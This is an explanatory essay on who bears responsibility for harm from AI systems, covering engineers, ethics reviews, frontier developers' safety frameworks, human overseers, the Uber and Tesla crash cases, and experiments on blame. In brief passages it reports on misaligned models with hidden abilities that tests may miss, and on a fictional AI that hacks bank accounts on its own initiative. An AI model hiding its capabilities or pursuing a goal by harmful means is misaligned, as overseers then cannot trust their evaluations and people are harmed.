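In the low-responsibility text, leading experts see a programmer's main role as technical. They say that fairness is the job of specialised teams, companies and governments, and that fully autonomous systems will eventually bear responsibility themselves. In the high-responsibility text, the experts see the role as both technical and ethical, and say that programmers share responsibility for fairness with the same teams, companies and governments. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements about correcting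 bias, such as a promise to take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalised groups.

The researchers also measured how much participants favoured equality between social groups, and divided them at the median score. Average intentions to correct bias were as follows:

| Participants | Low-responsibility text | High-responsibility text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Less egalitarian half | 3.71 | 5.02 |
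| More egalitarian half | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The overall difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and almost all of it came from the less egalitarian half. The more egalitarian half intended to correct bias whichever text they read. The median was only 2.5 on a seven-point scale of opposition to equality, so many people in the less egalitarian half still leaned towards equality.

Both texts described specialised teams as responsible, but only one described programmers as sharing that responsibility. Mentioning the teams therefore cannot explain the difference in results. If the finding carries over to real companies, an employer could set up an ethics team without weakening its programmers' intentions, provided it did not tell them that fairness was no longer their responsibility.

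The experiment had no group that read a neutral text, so the low-responsibility text may have lowered intentions, the high-responsibility text may have raised them, or both. The texts also differed in several claims. More seriously, participants rated statements very close to what the high-responsibility group had just read. Some may have agreed out of deference to the "leading experts" or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. McNamara and colleagues asked programmers to choose between concrete actions and found no effect from reading a code of ethics. The closer match between text and questions could explain why Román Almánzar and colleagues did find an effect. Their survey took about five minutes and didn't involve correcting any actual bias.

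### Do the guidelines cause the disclaimers?

These interviews suggest that many engineers, when they face questions about harm from an interviewer or in a guideline, reply that it is not theirs to deal with. The interviews do not show that responsible-AI practices weaken engineers' sense of responsibility, because the engineers may have thought this before anyone wrote the guideline. As early as 2002, Suchman described technology companies as treating their work as a series of hand-offs along an assembly line.

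Some engineers barely encounter the practices. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them in technical roles. One theme they had not found in the academic literature was practitioners' lack of awareness of, or contact with, accountability standards. Such standards can hardly have directly changed the attitudes of engineers who have never come across them. Another cause, Griffin suggested in her interview with Maastricht University, is that society does not take developers seriously as moral actors, so they don't have to take themselves seriously either.

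Some practices may still weaken engineers' sense of responsibility. One of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but regretted having no chance to take part in it. Another felt that answering an ethics form's questions about the wider business would exceed his authority. Widder and Nafus also suggest that model cards may appeal to engineers because the matter seems settled once someone has filled in the card. Experiences like these could teach engineers that ethics is management's job or just a matter of filling in a form. To know whether they did, we would need to know what the same engineers would have thought at a company with no forms and no ethics decisions from above.

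Comparing interviews from before and after AI guidelines spread would not settle this either. ChatGPT's release transformed public interest in AI, and it came between Vaast's two rounds and between those of Anthis and colleagues in 2021 and 2023. Any change in developers' attitudes could therefore have had many causes.

A randomised trial could separate the effect of an ethics checklist from the effect of knowing the whole system and its users. Suppose a large company plans to introduce a checklist for 200 engineering teams. It randomly chooses 100 teams to start now and has the rest wait a year. Within each group, it randomly chooses half the teams to receive a description of the whole system and regular contact with its users, while the other half continue to see only their own module. It assigns whole teams rather than individual engineers because colleagues talk to each other. Some months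 later, researchers put a known flaw into test data that each team receives from elsewhere, such as a loan dataset with no self-employed applicants. They record who reports the flaw and how quickly, then ask everyone whose job it was to report it.

If checklists weaken engineers' sense of responsibility, teams with a checklist should report fewer flaws from outside their module than teams without one. If a checklist only prompts engineers to voice an attitude they already had, teams with one may disclaim responsibility more often when asked but should report just as many flaws. If teams that know the whole system report far more flaws whether or not they have a checklist, the division of work is probably a bigger problem than the checklists.

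### When the disclaimer is true

Engineers can reply that they disclaim responsibility because they lack the power to act. The academic who invented the person detector could not have stopped a power plant from attaching it to a gate. An open-source developer cannot recall code that thousands of people have downloaded. Widder and Nafus say that the translation engineer's remarks felt like statements of fact rather than attempts to excuse himself. Making these engineers sign a form about distant harms would not give them any more control over those harms.

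Other engineers have more power than such disclaimers suggest. Griffin asked 37 of her 40 developers whether they could pause a project or withdraw a module to investigate a potential harm. Nearly half (17) said yes, 13 said they could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said no. The developers also thought that senior staff had more power to intervene than junior staff, and that everyone had less once a system was in use. They had been willing to talk about ethics and were describing their own authority, so the figures may not hold for developers in general.

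Engineers can also have partial control. One participant in the study by Widder and Nafus said his team had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. A determined customer could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work. Another participant had watched a client's videos of garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. The client wanted software to track the workers' movements, and she feared that it would count a short rest as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

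Some disclaimers hide the speaker's choices. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, much as ethics guidelines do. The translation engineer, for instance, said that the data "was taken from official available sources". One practitioner interviewed by Orr and Davis did not want to spend a week on a task, having "only got the afternoon". Even if the deadline was real, the practitioner still decided what to leave out.

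*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. By that standard, everyone in the power-plant chain had a small duty. The academic could have stated that most of his test photographs showed people in daylight, and the maintainer could have repeated this in the library. The integrator's engineer could have written that the detector was suitable only for alarms with a guard as backup. The plant technician could have asked a colleague to stand in the gateway in a raincoat, with the motor switched off, to see whether the detector noticed. Whether any of them is to blame for failing to act depends partly on what they should have realised at the time.

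## What changes when a separate team reviews ethics and safety

Many companies now assign ethics to specialists, so engineers who regard it as somebody else's job are sometimes right. Typically, engineers describe their project to a reviewer or committee, and the company releases it only after an authorized person approves it. How this affects the engineers' responsibility depends largely on what they disclose and whether the reviewers can stop a project.

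### A review from start to finish

Suppose the software company requires a review of the loan model before release. The team lead begins with an assessment form. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a form that Microsoft publishes ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). The team describes the system, its purpose and the people it affects, then works through a list of fairness goals. One goal applies to systems that affect how resources or opportunities are allocated in areas such as finance, employment and housing. For this goal, the team must identify the people affected, choose which demographic groups to prioritise, and explain how the system might affect each group. If a goal does not apply, the team enters "N/A".

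The goal about resources applies to the loan model. But a team thinking about demographic groups might list women, older people and ethnic minorities, and never consider the self-employed. The form would expose the problem only if the data engineer mentioned the records he had deleted, or if a reviewer asked who was missing from the data.

The reviewer reads the form and the tester's results, asks for more tests if necessary, and recommends approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. An executive or committee then makes the decision and signs it. The company keeps the form, the results, the recommendation and the signature. If the bank later complains about the rejections, these records should show whether anyone asked about self-employed applicants and who approved the release. A company that lets the team lead overrule the reviewer will have much the same records, even though its reviewer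 could not have stopped the release.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers publish their decision procedures only for extreme risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It does not cover much smaller harms, such as a loan model wrongly rejecting 600 people.

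Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or deployment can go ahead. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, only after approving the report. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

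The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, points out that a Risk Report allows Anthropic to call the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. In some cases Anthropic must also commission an external review. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. They normally have 30 days to comment on a report the executives have already approved.

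At OpenAI, the decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which appears to mean the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. According to OpenAI, the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a site run by critics of OpenAI, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

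Anthropic's procedure has no step at which the engineers who trained a model sign for it. The section on allocating responsibility in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names only two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union. Engineers probably could not have decided on the release of a major model before these frameworks existed, so the frameworks did not take that decision away from them. Their main effect is that outsiders can learn which executives to question.

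They also create records that could make it harder for those executives to claim ignorance. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its case on one threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, as eight numbered claims. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, for example if models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

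At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the unredacted reports. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. This helps an engineer who thinks a colleague skipped a required test, but it helps less if executives follow every step and still make a reckless decision. The annual outside review has the same weakness, because it examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Following procedures still matters. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal, but such tests can make a model look less capable than it is.

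Executives can also stop releases without waiting for a review to require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### From individual advocates to specialists

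Most companies that build AI are not frontier developers, and researchers know much more about how these companies handle ethics than about how frontier developers do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025.

In studies up to about 2022, responsible-AI work usually depended on individual advocates. Developers found biases by chance or discussed them informally, and some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. Since 2023, researchers have more often found people in dedicated jobs, including responsible-AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Fairness testing and documentation have become more routine, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's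 performance targets.

Tools have spread in a similar way. Before 2022, few participants were familiar with tools such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which help developers check whether a model treats groups differently. More recent participants use these tools in their daily work and adapt them to their own products. Companies have also introduced mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees.

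Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a low priority compared with other AI development. The teams doing it are understaffed and often have to work within schedules and budgets that product teams set. In studies from 2024 and 2025, participants said that checks for bias were superficial because they lacked time. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees burned out, and others chose projects with better resources. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies because they were struggling to survive.

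These findings mostly describe what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies included controlled experiments. People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI may care more about it than their colleagues do, and be quicker to notice neglect. The 120 papers suggest that the problem isn't limited to a few companies, but their number doesn't remove this bias if most of them recruited in the same way. It is less clear whether the problem is as bad at frontier developers, and Deng and colleagues call for more research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

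### Engineers who think responsible AI does not apply to them

Nahar and colleagues looked for people who were not advocates. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing work at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, prepared training and coached staff. Data scientists largely ignored these efforts. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. Another, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. One team filled them in afterwards just to show clients it had complied.

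The researchers then tested whether better prompts would help. They asked 29 practitioners, most of whom did not champion responsible AI, to identify possible harms from their own projects, using two fairness goals from Microsoft's form. Everyone did the first task unaided. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either ordinary AI-generated stories about how their system could hurt someone or "sticky" stories, which an AI pipeline had made more surprising, concrete and severe. In one sticky story, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who relies on it.

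| Stories in the second task | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.4 |

One participant who worked on code generation said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it," and recorded no harms in the two minutes they spent on the first task. After reading the sticky stories, the same person accepted that a model could be too closely fitted to English and serve other programmers badly.

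The two kinds of story were about the same length, so extra reading is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But a researcher sat with the participants and asked them to think aloud, which probably made them more careful than they would be at work. The experiment also measured how many harms they noticed, not how many they fixed. Two months later, only nine people answered a follow-up survey, too few to show whether the stories had a lasting effect.

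### Relief, lost habits and better information

An engineer may feel less responsible for harm once her project passes review. The tester on the loan team might notice an odd pattern in the rejections, remember that the reviewers approved the model, and say nothing. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The team that filled in its templates for clients clearly wanted proof of compliance, but its members may not have felt any less responsible. Researchers could test the effect by showing engineers the same warning sign in two similar projects, one that had passed review and one that had never been reviewed, and comparing how often they investigated.

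Companies may find a completed review reassuring too. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing what it builds. They cite legal scholarship on courts that accepted such procedures as evidence of care.

Engineers might also stop asking questions because asking has become the reviewers' job. Nahar and colleagues met many engineers who did not ask, but review is unlikely to be the main cause in an organisation where staff barely used the templates. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed from 2019 to 2022, developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, so few of them had been in the habit of asking about it.

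Seven participants in the experiment worked for companies that enforced responsible-AI practices, and they tended to see the process as a bureaucratic burden. One of them, after reading ordinary stories, asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who read sticky stories thought about the risks in more depth. If compulsory reviews had dulled their curiosity, an hour with these stories revived it, at least temporarily.

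The claim that reviews and their supporting tools give engineers better information has more support. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said a Google guidebook revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. Several others found companies building databases of user-reported failures. The sticky-story experiment adds causal evidence that the prompts in an assessment affect what engineers notice, although it did not compare companies with and without reviews.

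People can also misread the information. Some practitioners calculated every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Others tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded sex, which often fails because other columns reveal a person's sex. Reviewers may not catch these mistakes, since more than 120 papers report that even people whose job is responsible AI often lack the necessary expertise or training.

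When a review does uncover a problem and the engineers hear about it, they can no longer plead ignorance.

### Responsibility without authority

Critics say that reviews let engineers avoid responsibility, while ethics staff often complain that companies expect them to prevent harm without giving them the power to do so. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues described such workers as "ethics entrepreneurs", who had to persuade others to take ethics seriously and took personal risks when they raised problems.

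Specialist roles have not solved this. Deng and colleagues found that these jobs can be insecure and that people often work beyond their formal duties to keep responsible-AI efforts going. One proposed remedy is an algorithm review board, modelled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. Such boards are rare, and many lack clear authority, enough resources or a proper place in the development process.

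Suppose the reviewer of the loan model receives the file two days before launch, notices that self-employed borrowers are missing, and asks for a delay. She can only advise, and the team lead refuses. When the rejections become a scandal, the company's executives ask her, rather than the team lead, why the review failed. Yet the review made the team lead more blameworthy, because he learned of the problem and could have stopped the release. A right to block the release would have given the reviewer control to match her responsibility.

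Companies also have to choose between a separate team and specialists who work alongside engineers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

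A single named team is easier for regulators, reporters and staff to hold to account. But TNW also points out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that its members may work less closely with the models than the engineers who build them. In early August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The new arrangement evidently did not prevent OpenAI from acting on a warning, but the company has not said who decided to slow the model.

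## How responsibility moves to users, operators and human overseers

After a developer releases a model, people outside the company decide how to use it, and the developer can pass some responsibility to them. Developers do this mainly by publishing usage policies, disclaiming liability in contracts, and requiring human oversight (keeping a human "in the loop").

### Policies, contracts and the human in the loop

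A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model and which precautions they must take. If the software company's policy forbids the bank to reject anyone on the score alone, the bank takes on a duty to consider other evidence. It can easily check whether its loan officers do so, but it can't easily discover the flaw in the training data, because nobody has told it about the missing records. Usage policies therefore work much better against misuse that a customer would recognise, such as fraud, than against defects that only the developer knows about. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also keeps some control, since it can cut off customers who break the policy.

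A developer can use a contract to exclude or cap its own liability and require the customer to cover the cost if somebody else sues. The customer then takes on a financial risk that it may be badly placed to judge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft, points out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. A small lender, for example, probably can't hire its own testers as a large bank can.

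A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. The 600 self-employed applicants didn't, so they can still sue the software company if the law gives them a claim. The contract doesn't change anyone's moral responsibility either, because the data engineer deleted the same records regardless of its terms. Legislators can shift liability more firmly than a contract can, and some bills would leave it with the doctors and lawyers who use AI.

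A human-in-the-loop rule gives someone at the customer the duty to catch the system's errors. The EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. The developer usually designs the screen, the alerts and the available actions, and so largely determines how well that person can do the job. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply the usual conditions of control and knowledge to these overseers, who must understand what is going wrong and how to prevent it, and must be able to affect the outcome. The bank's hurried loan officers, who see only a score, meet neither condition. Even overseers who start with enough information and time may come to approve whatever the system recommends. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* leaves the organisation using the system to prevent this through training and procedures.

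### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. A critic who calls someone a moral crumple zone therefore has to show both that she had little control and that she took blame that belonged to others.

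The best-known test case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

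Uber had given Vasquez a demanding job. According to the NTSB's full report, the company's procedures required her to monitor both the road and the system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

Uber's engineers had built software that relied heavily on the operator doing so. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It also could not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, because the design left that to the operator.

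Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Fortune (2019) reports that automatic braking was limited to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". A test car that stops suddenly for every false alarm is also dangerous.

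Managers had made the safety driver's job harder. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

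The consequences were very uneven:

- Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).
- Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. A county attorney found no basis for charging the company with a crime and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes, did not explain why.
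- The engineers remained anonymous. The NTSB's findings attribute the design to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group as a whole, and press reports of the case mention no charges against any individual engineer.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description, because she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to respond. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Even by her lawyers' account, she was not watching the road. They said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees, and that the television show she was accused of watching was playing on another phone.

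But she had less control than Uber's procedures assumed. Few people can stay alert for hours while a car drives itself without incident, and the colleague who might have noticed her looking down was no longer there. Her lawyer argued that, with one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. She seems to deserve some of the blame, but it is hard to justify prosecuting only her.

We can test whether the safety driver's role reduced the engineers' responsibility by imagining the same car on the same road with nobody at the wheel. An engineer who knew that the software delayed braking would have had no excuse for letting the car on the road, and Uber would probably never have allowed it. With a safety driver on board, the engineer could reasonably think that somebody would brake. This excuse is weaker if he knew that she was working alone and that people in her position tend to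 stop paying attention, but an engineer who worked only on classifying objects may not have known either fact.

Vasquez's criminal conviction didn't necessarily spare anyone at Uber, because prosecutors might have charged nobody if there had been no safety driver. The NTSB's chair, Robert Sumwalt, still publicly criticised the company, calling the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

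### A jury divides the fault

Drivers of ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems have a job similar to Vasquez's, but they are not trained or paid for it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

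Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, which CBT News breaks down into $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages.

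The judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the award or at least reduce the punitive damages (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

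So a jury can blame a distracted driver for most of a crash and still make the manufacturer pay heavily. But the victims in this case were bystanders, while in most fatal Autopilot crashes the person killed is the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that a driver who sued and was found 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states. Making the driver responsible for supervising the car therefore protects the manufacturer much better against claims by its own customers than against claims by other people on the road. The jury in this case assigned no share of the fault to any engineer.

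Drivers also need accurate information about how much supervision the system requires. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled drivers, as 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). If a company tells drivers to stay alert but gives them the impression that the car can manage alone, they are less able to judge how closely to supervise it.

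### Experiments on blame

Experiments published in 2026 complicate an assumption often made by critics who talk of moral crumple zones, that people naturally blame the human closest to the harm.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a user named Henry Brown asks it to "generate money quickly", and the system chooses the method. In another, he orders the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

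A later experiment, with 159 participants in the final analysis, added the developer. In the version with the innocent request, the developer had failed to carry out adequate safety tests. In the version with the malicious order, it had discovered in testing that the system could plan attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. The average blame ratings were as follows:

| Version | User | AI system | Developer |
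|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent request, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| Innocent request, developer tested inadequately | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Malicious order, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| Malicious order, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |

The developer received the most blame when the user meant no harm, and a great deal even when the user was a criminal. Participants blamed the innocent user less when the scenario included the developer, although his conduct was worse in that version. He had left the system running while he went shopping, and the developer said it expected users to supervise continuously. This expectation resembles a human-oversight rule, but it didn't lead participants to blame the user instead of the developer.

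These participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong. People harmed by AI systems outside an experiment seldom do, at least until a court or an investigator obtains the company's records. The mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues could not assign fault to a developer, and many moved blame from the AI system to the user or the victim. Together, the two studies suggest that people are willing to blame developers if they are told what the developer did. The developer in the experiment was a company, so the ratings do not show how people would judge one of its engineers.

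*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation close to that of the bank's loan officers. Its four experiments gave about 1,800 participants in total a story about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team consisted of either two employees or one employee and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, sometimes imagining themselves as the employee and sometimes judging somebody else.

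In every experiment, participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other team member was an AI system. In one experiment, participants judging another person's team gave an employee working with AI about 65 points, compared with 51 to 54 for an employee working with a human colleague. Participants also took more responsibility themselves when they imagined working with AI. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague, which partly explained the difference.

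This is better evidence for the moral crumple zone, because the employee had done nothing to deserve the extra responsibility. It doesn't show that the developer escaped blame, since participants could choose only between the two team members. It is also more consistent with Carro and Lagnado's results than it first appears. Their participants blamed the AI system more than the user when the system chose its own method, and less when it followed orders. In both studies, participants put more of the blame on the human when the system seemed to have little freedom.

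Faas and colleagues studied how overseers feel. They asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose an action. There were six possible actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select any of the six, or only four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

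Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options made no significant difference to how responsible participants considered the drone's developer. At least in the eyes of the overseers with no real choice, this looks more like a loss of responsibility than a transfer to the developer.

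The same group also made the best decisions in the first nine situations. Restricting the overseer made the drone safer but reduced the human's approval to a formality. A company might be right to accept that tradeoff, but it could not then fairly present the overseer as the person in charge. The experiment measured only how people in a simulation felt about themselves, not whether prosecutors would blame them, as they blamed Vasquez. An overseer may feel blameless and still end up in court.

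### When users control the risk best

Defenders of these practices can reply that responsibility often belongs with users and deployers because they control the risk best. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that users best understand their own use of a system, and therefore what is at stake if it fails. Only McGee could have decided not to reach for his phone. The bank chose the cut-off score, knew its applicants, and could have compared its rejections with those of the previous year. If it had no responsibility for the outcome, it would have little reason to make that comparison.

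The argument is stronger still for someone who deliberately misuses a model. A developer that had to prevent every possible misuse might have to watch its customers closely or refuse many harmless requests. Developers can reasonably expect adults not to order a bank robbery. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the malicious user most, but they did not think his guilt excused a company that had known about the danger.

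Many experts assign developers more of the responsibility for addressing the risks that general-purpose models pose across society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3 for most risks. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

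The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a high rating means a group should act, not that it is to blame for past harm. The developers it rated were organisations, not individual engineers.

Even when users are the right people to be responsible, they need the means to do the job. The software company could provide much of this by telling the bank about the deleted records, supplying error rates for self-employed applicants, and showing loan officers more than a score. The bank would have to give the officers enough time and let them overrule the model. If the officers still rejected the same 600 people, they and the bank would deserve much of the blame.

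## Who is sued or prosecuted when an AI system causes harm

A court can hold a bank, a software company and individual engineers liable for the same harm, but people who sue usually choose a defendant who can pay. This kept the risk of being sued low for employed engineers long before their companies wrote ethics principles or set up review boards.

### Why employers usually pay

Vicarious liability applies to an employer even if its managers did nothing wrong. For example, if the integrator's engineer was careless in training the detector only on footage from a dry July, the cleaner whose arm the power plant's gate broke can sue the integrator for that carelessness.

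The engineer remains personally liable too, and the cleaner could sue both. But she has little reason to sue the engineer, because the integrator probably has insurance and far more money. She would also have to show that the engineer personally owed a duty of care to a stranger at a plant the engineer may never have visited.

An employer that has paid compensation for an employee's carelessness can, in principle, recover the money from the employee. In the 1957 English case *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm, and the House of Lords allowed the firm to claim the father's compensation back from the son. The ruling was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to make such claims except against employees who had colluded or misbehaved wilfully.

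In California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, the Labor Code instead requires employers to cover (indemnify) the losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs or obeying instructions. This applies even if the instructions were unlawful, unless the employee believed at the time that they were. An engineer could therefore lose this protection if a safety review convinced her that a planned release was illegal and she went ahead on her manager's orders.

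Many people harmed by AI systems would struggle to sue anyone. The 600 self-employed applicants who were refused loans suffered a purely financial loss, and American courts often reject negligence claims for such losses under the economic loss rule. US lending discrimination law covers grounds such as race, sex and age, but not self-employment. The applicants might therefore have no claim against the engineers, the software company or the bank unless the rejections also disproportionately affected a protected group.

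### The failure of software malpractice

Patients and clients can sue doctors and lawyers personally for malpractice, a form of negligence that courts judge by the standards of the profession. American courts have almost always rejected similar claims by businesses over bad software.

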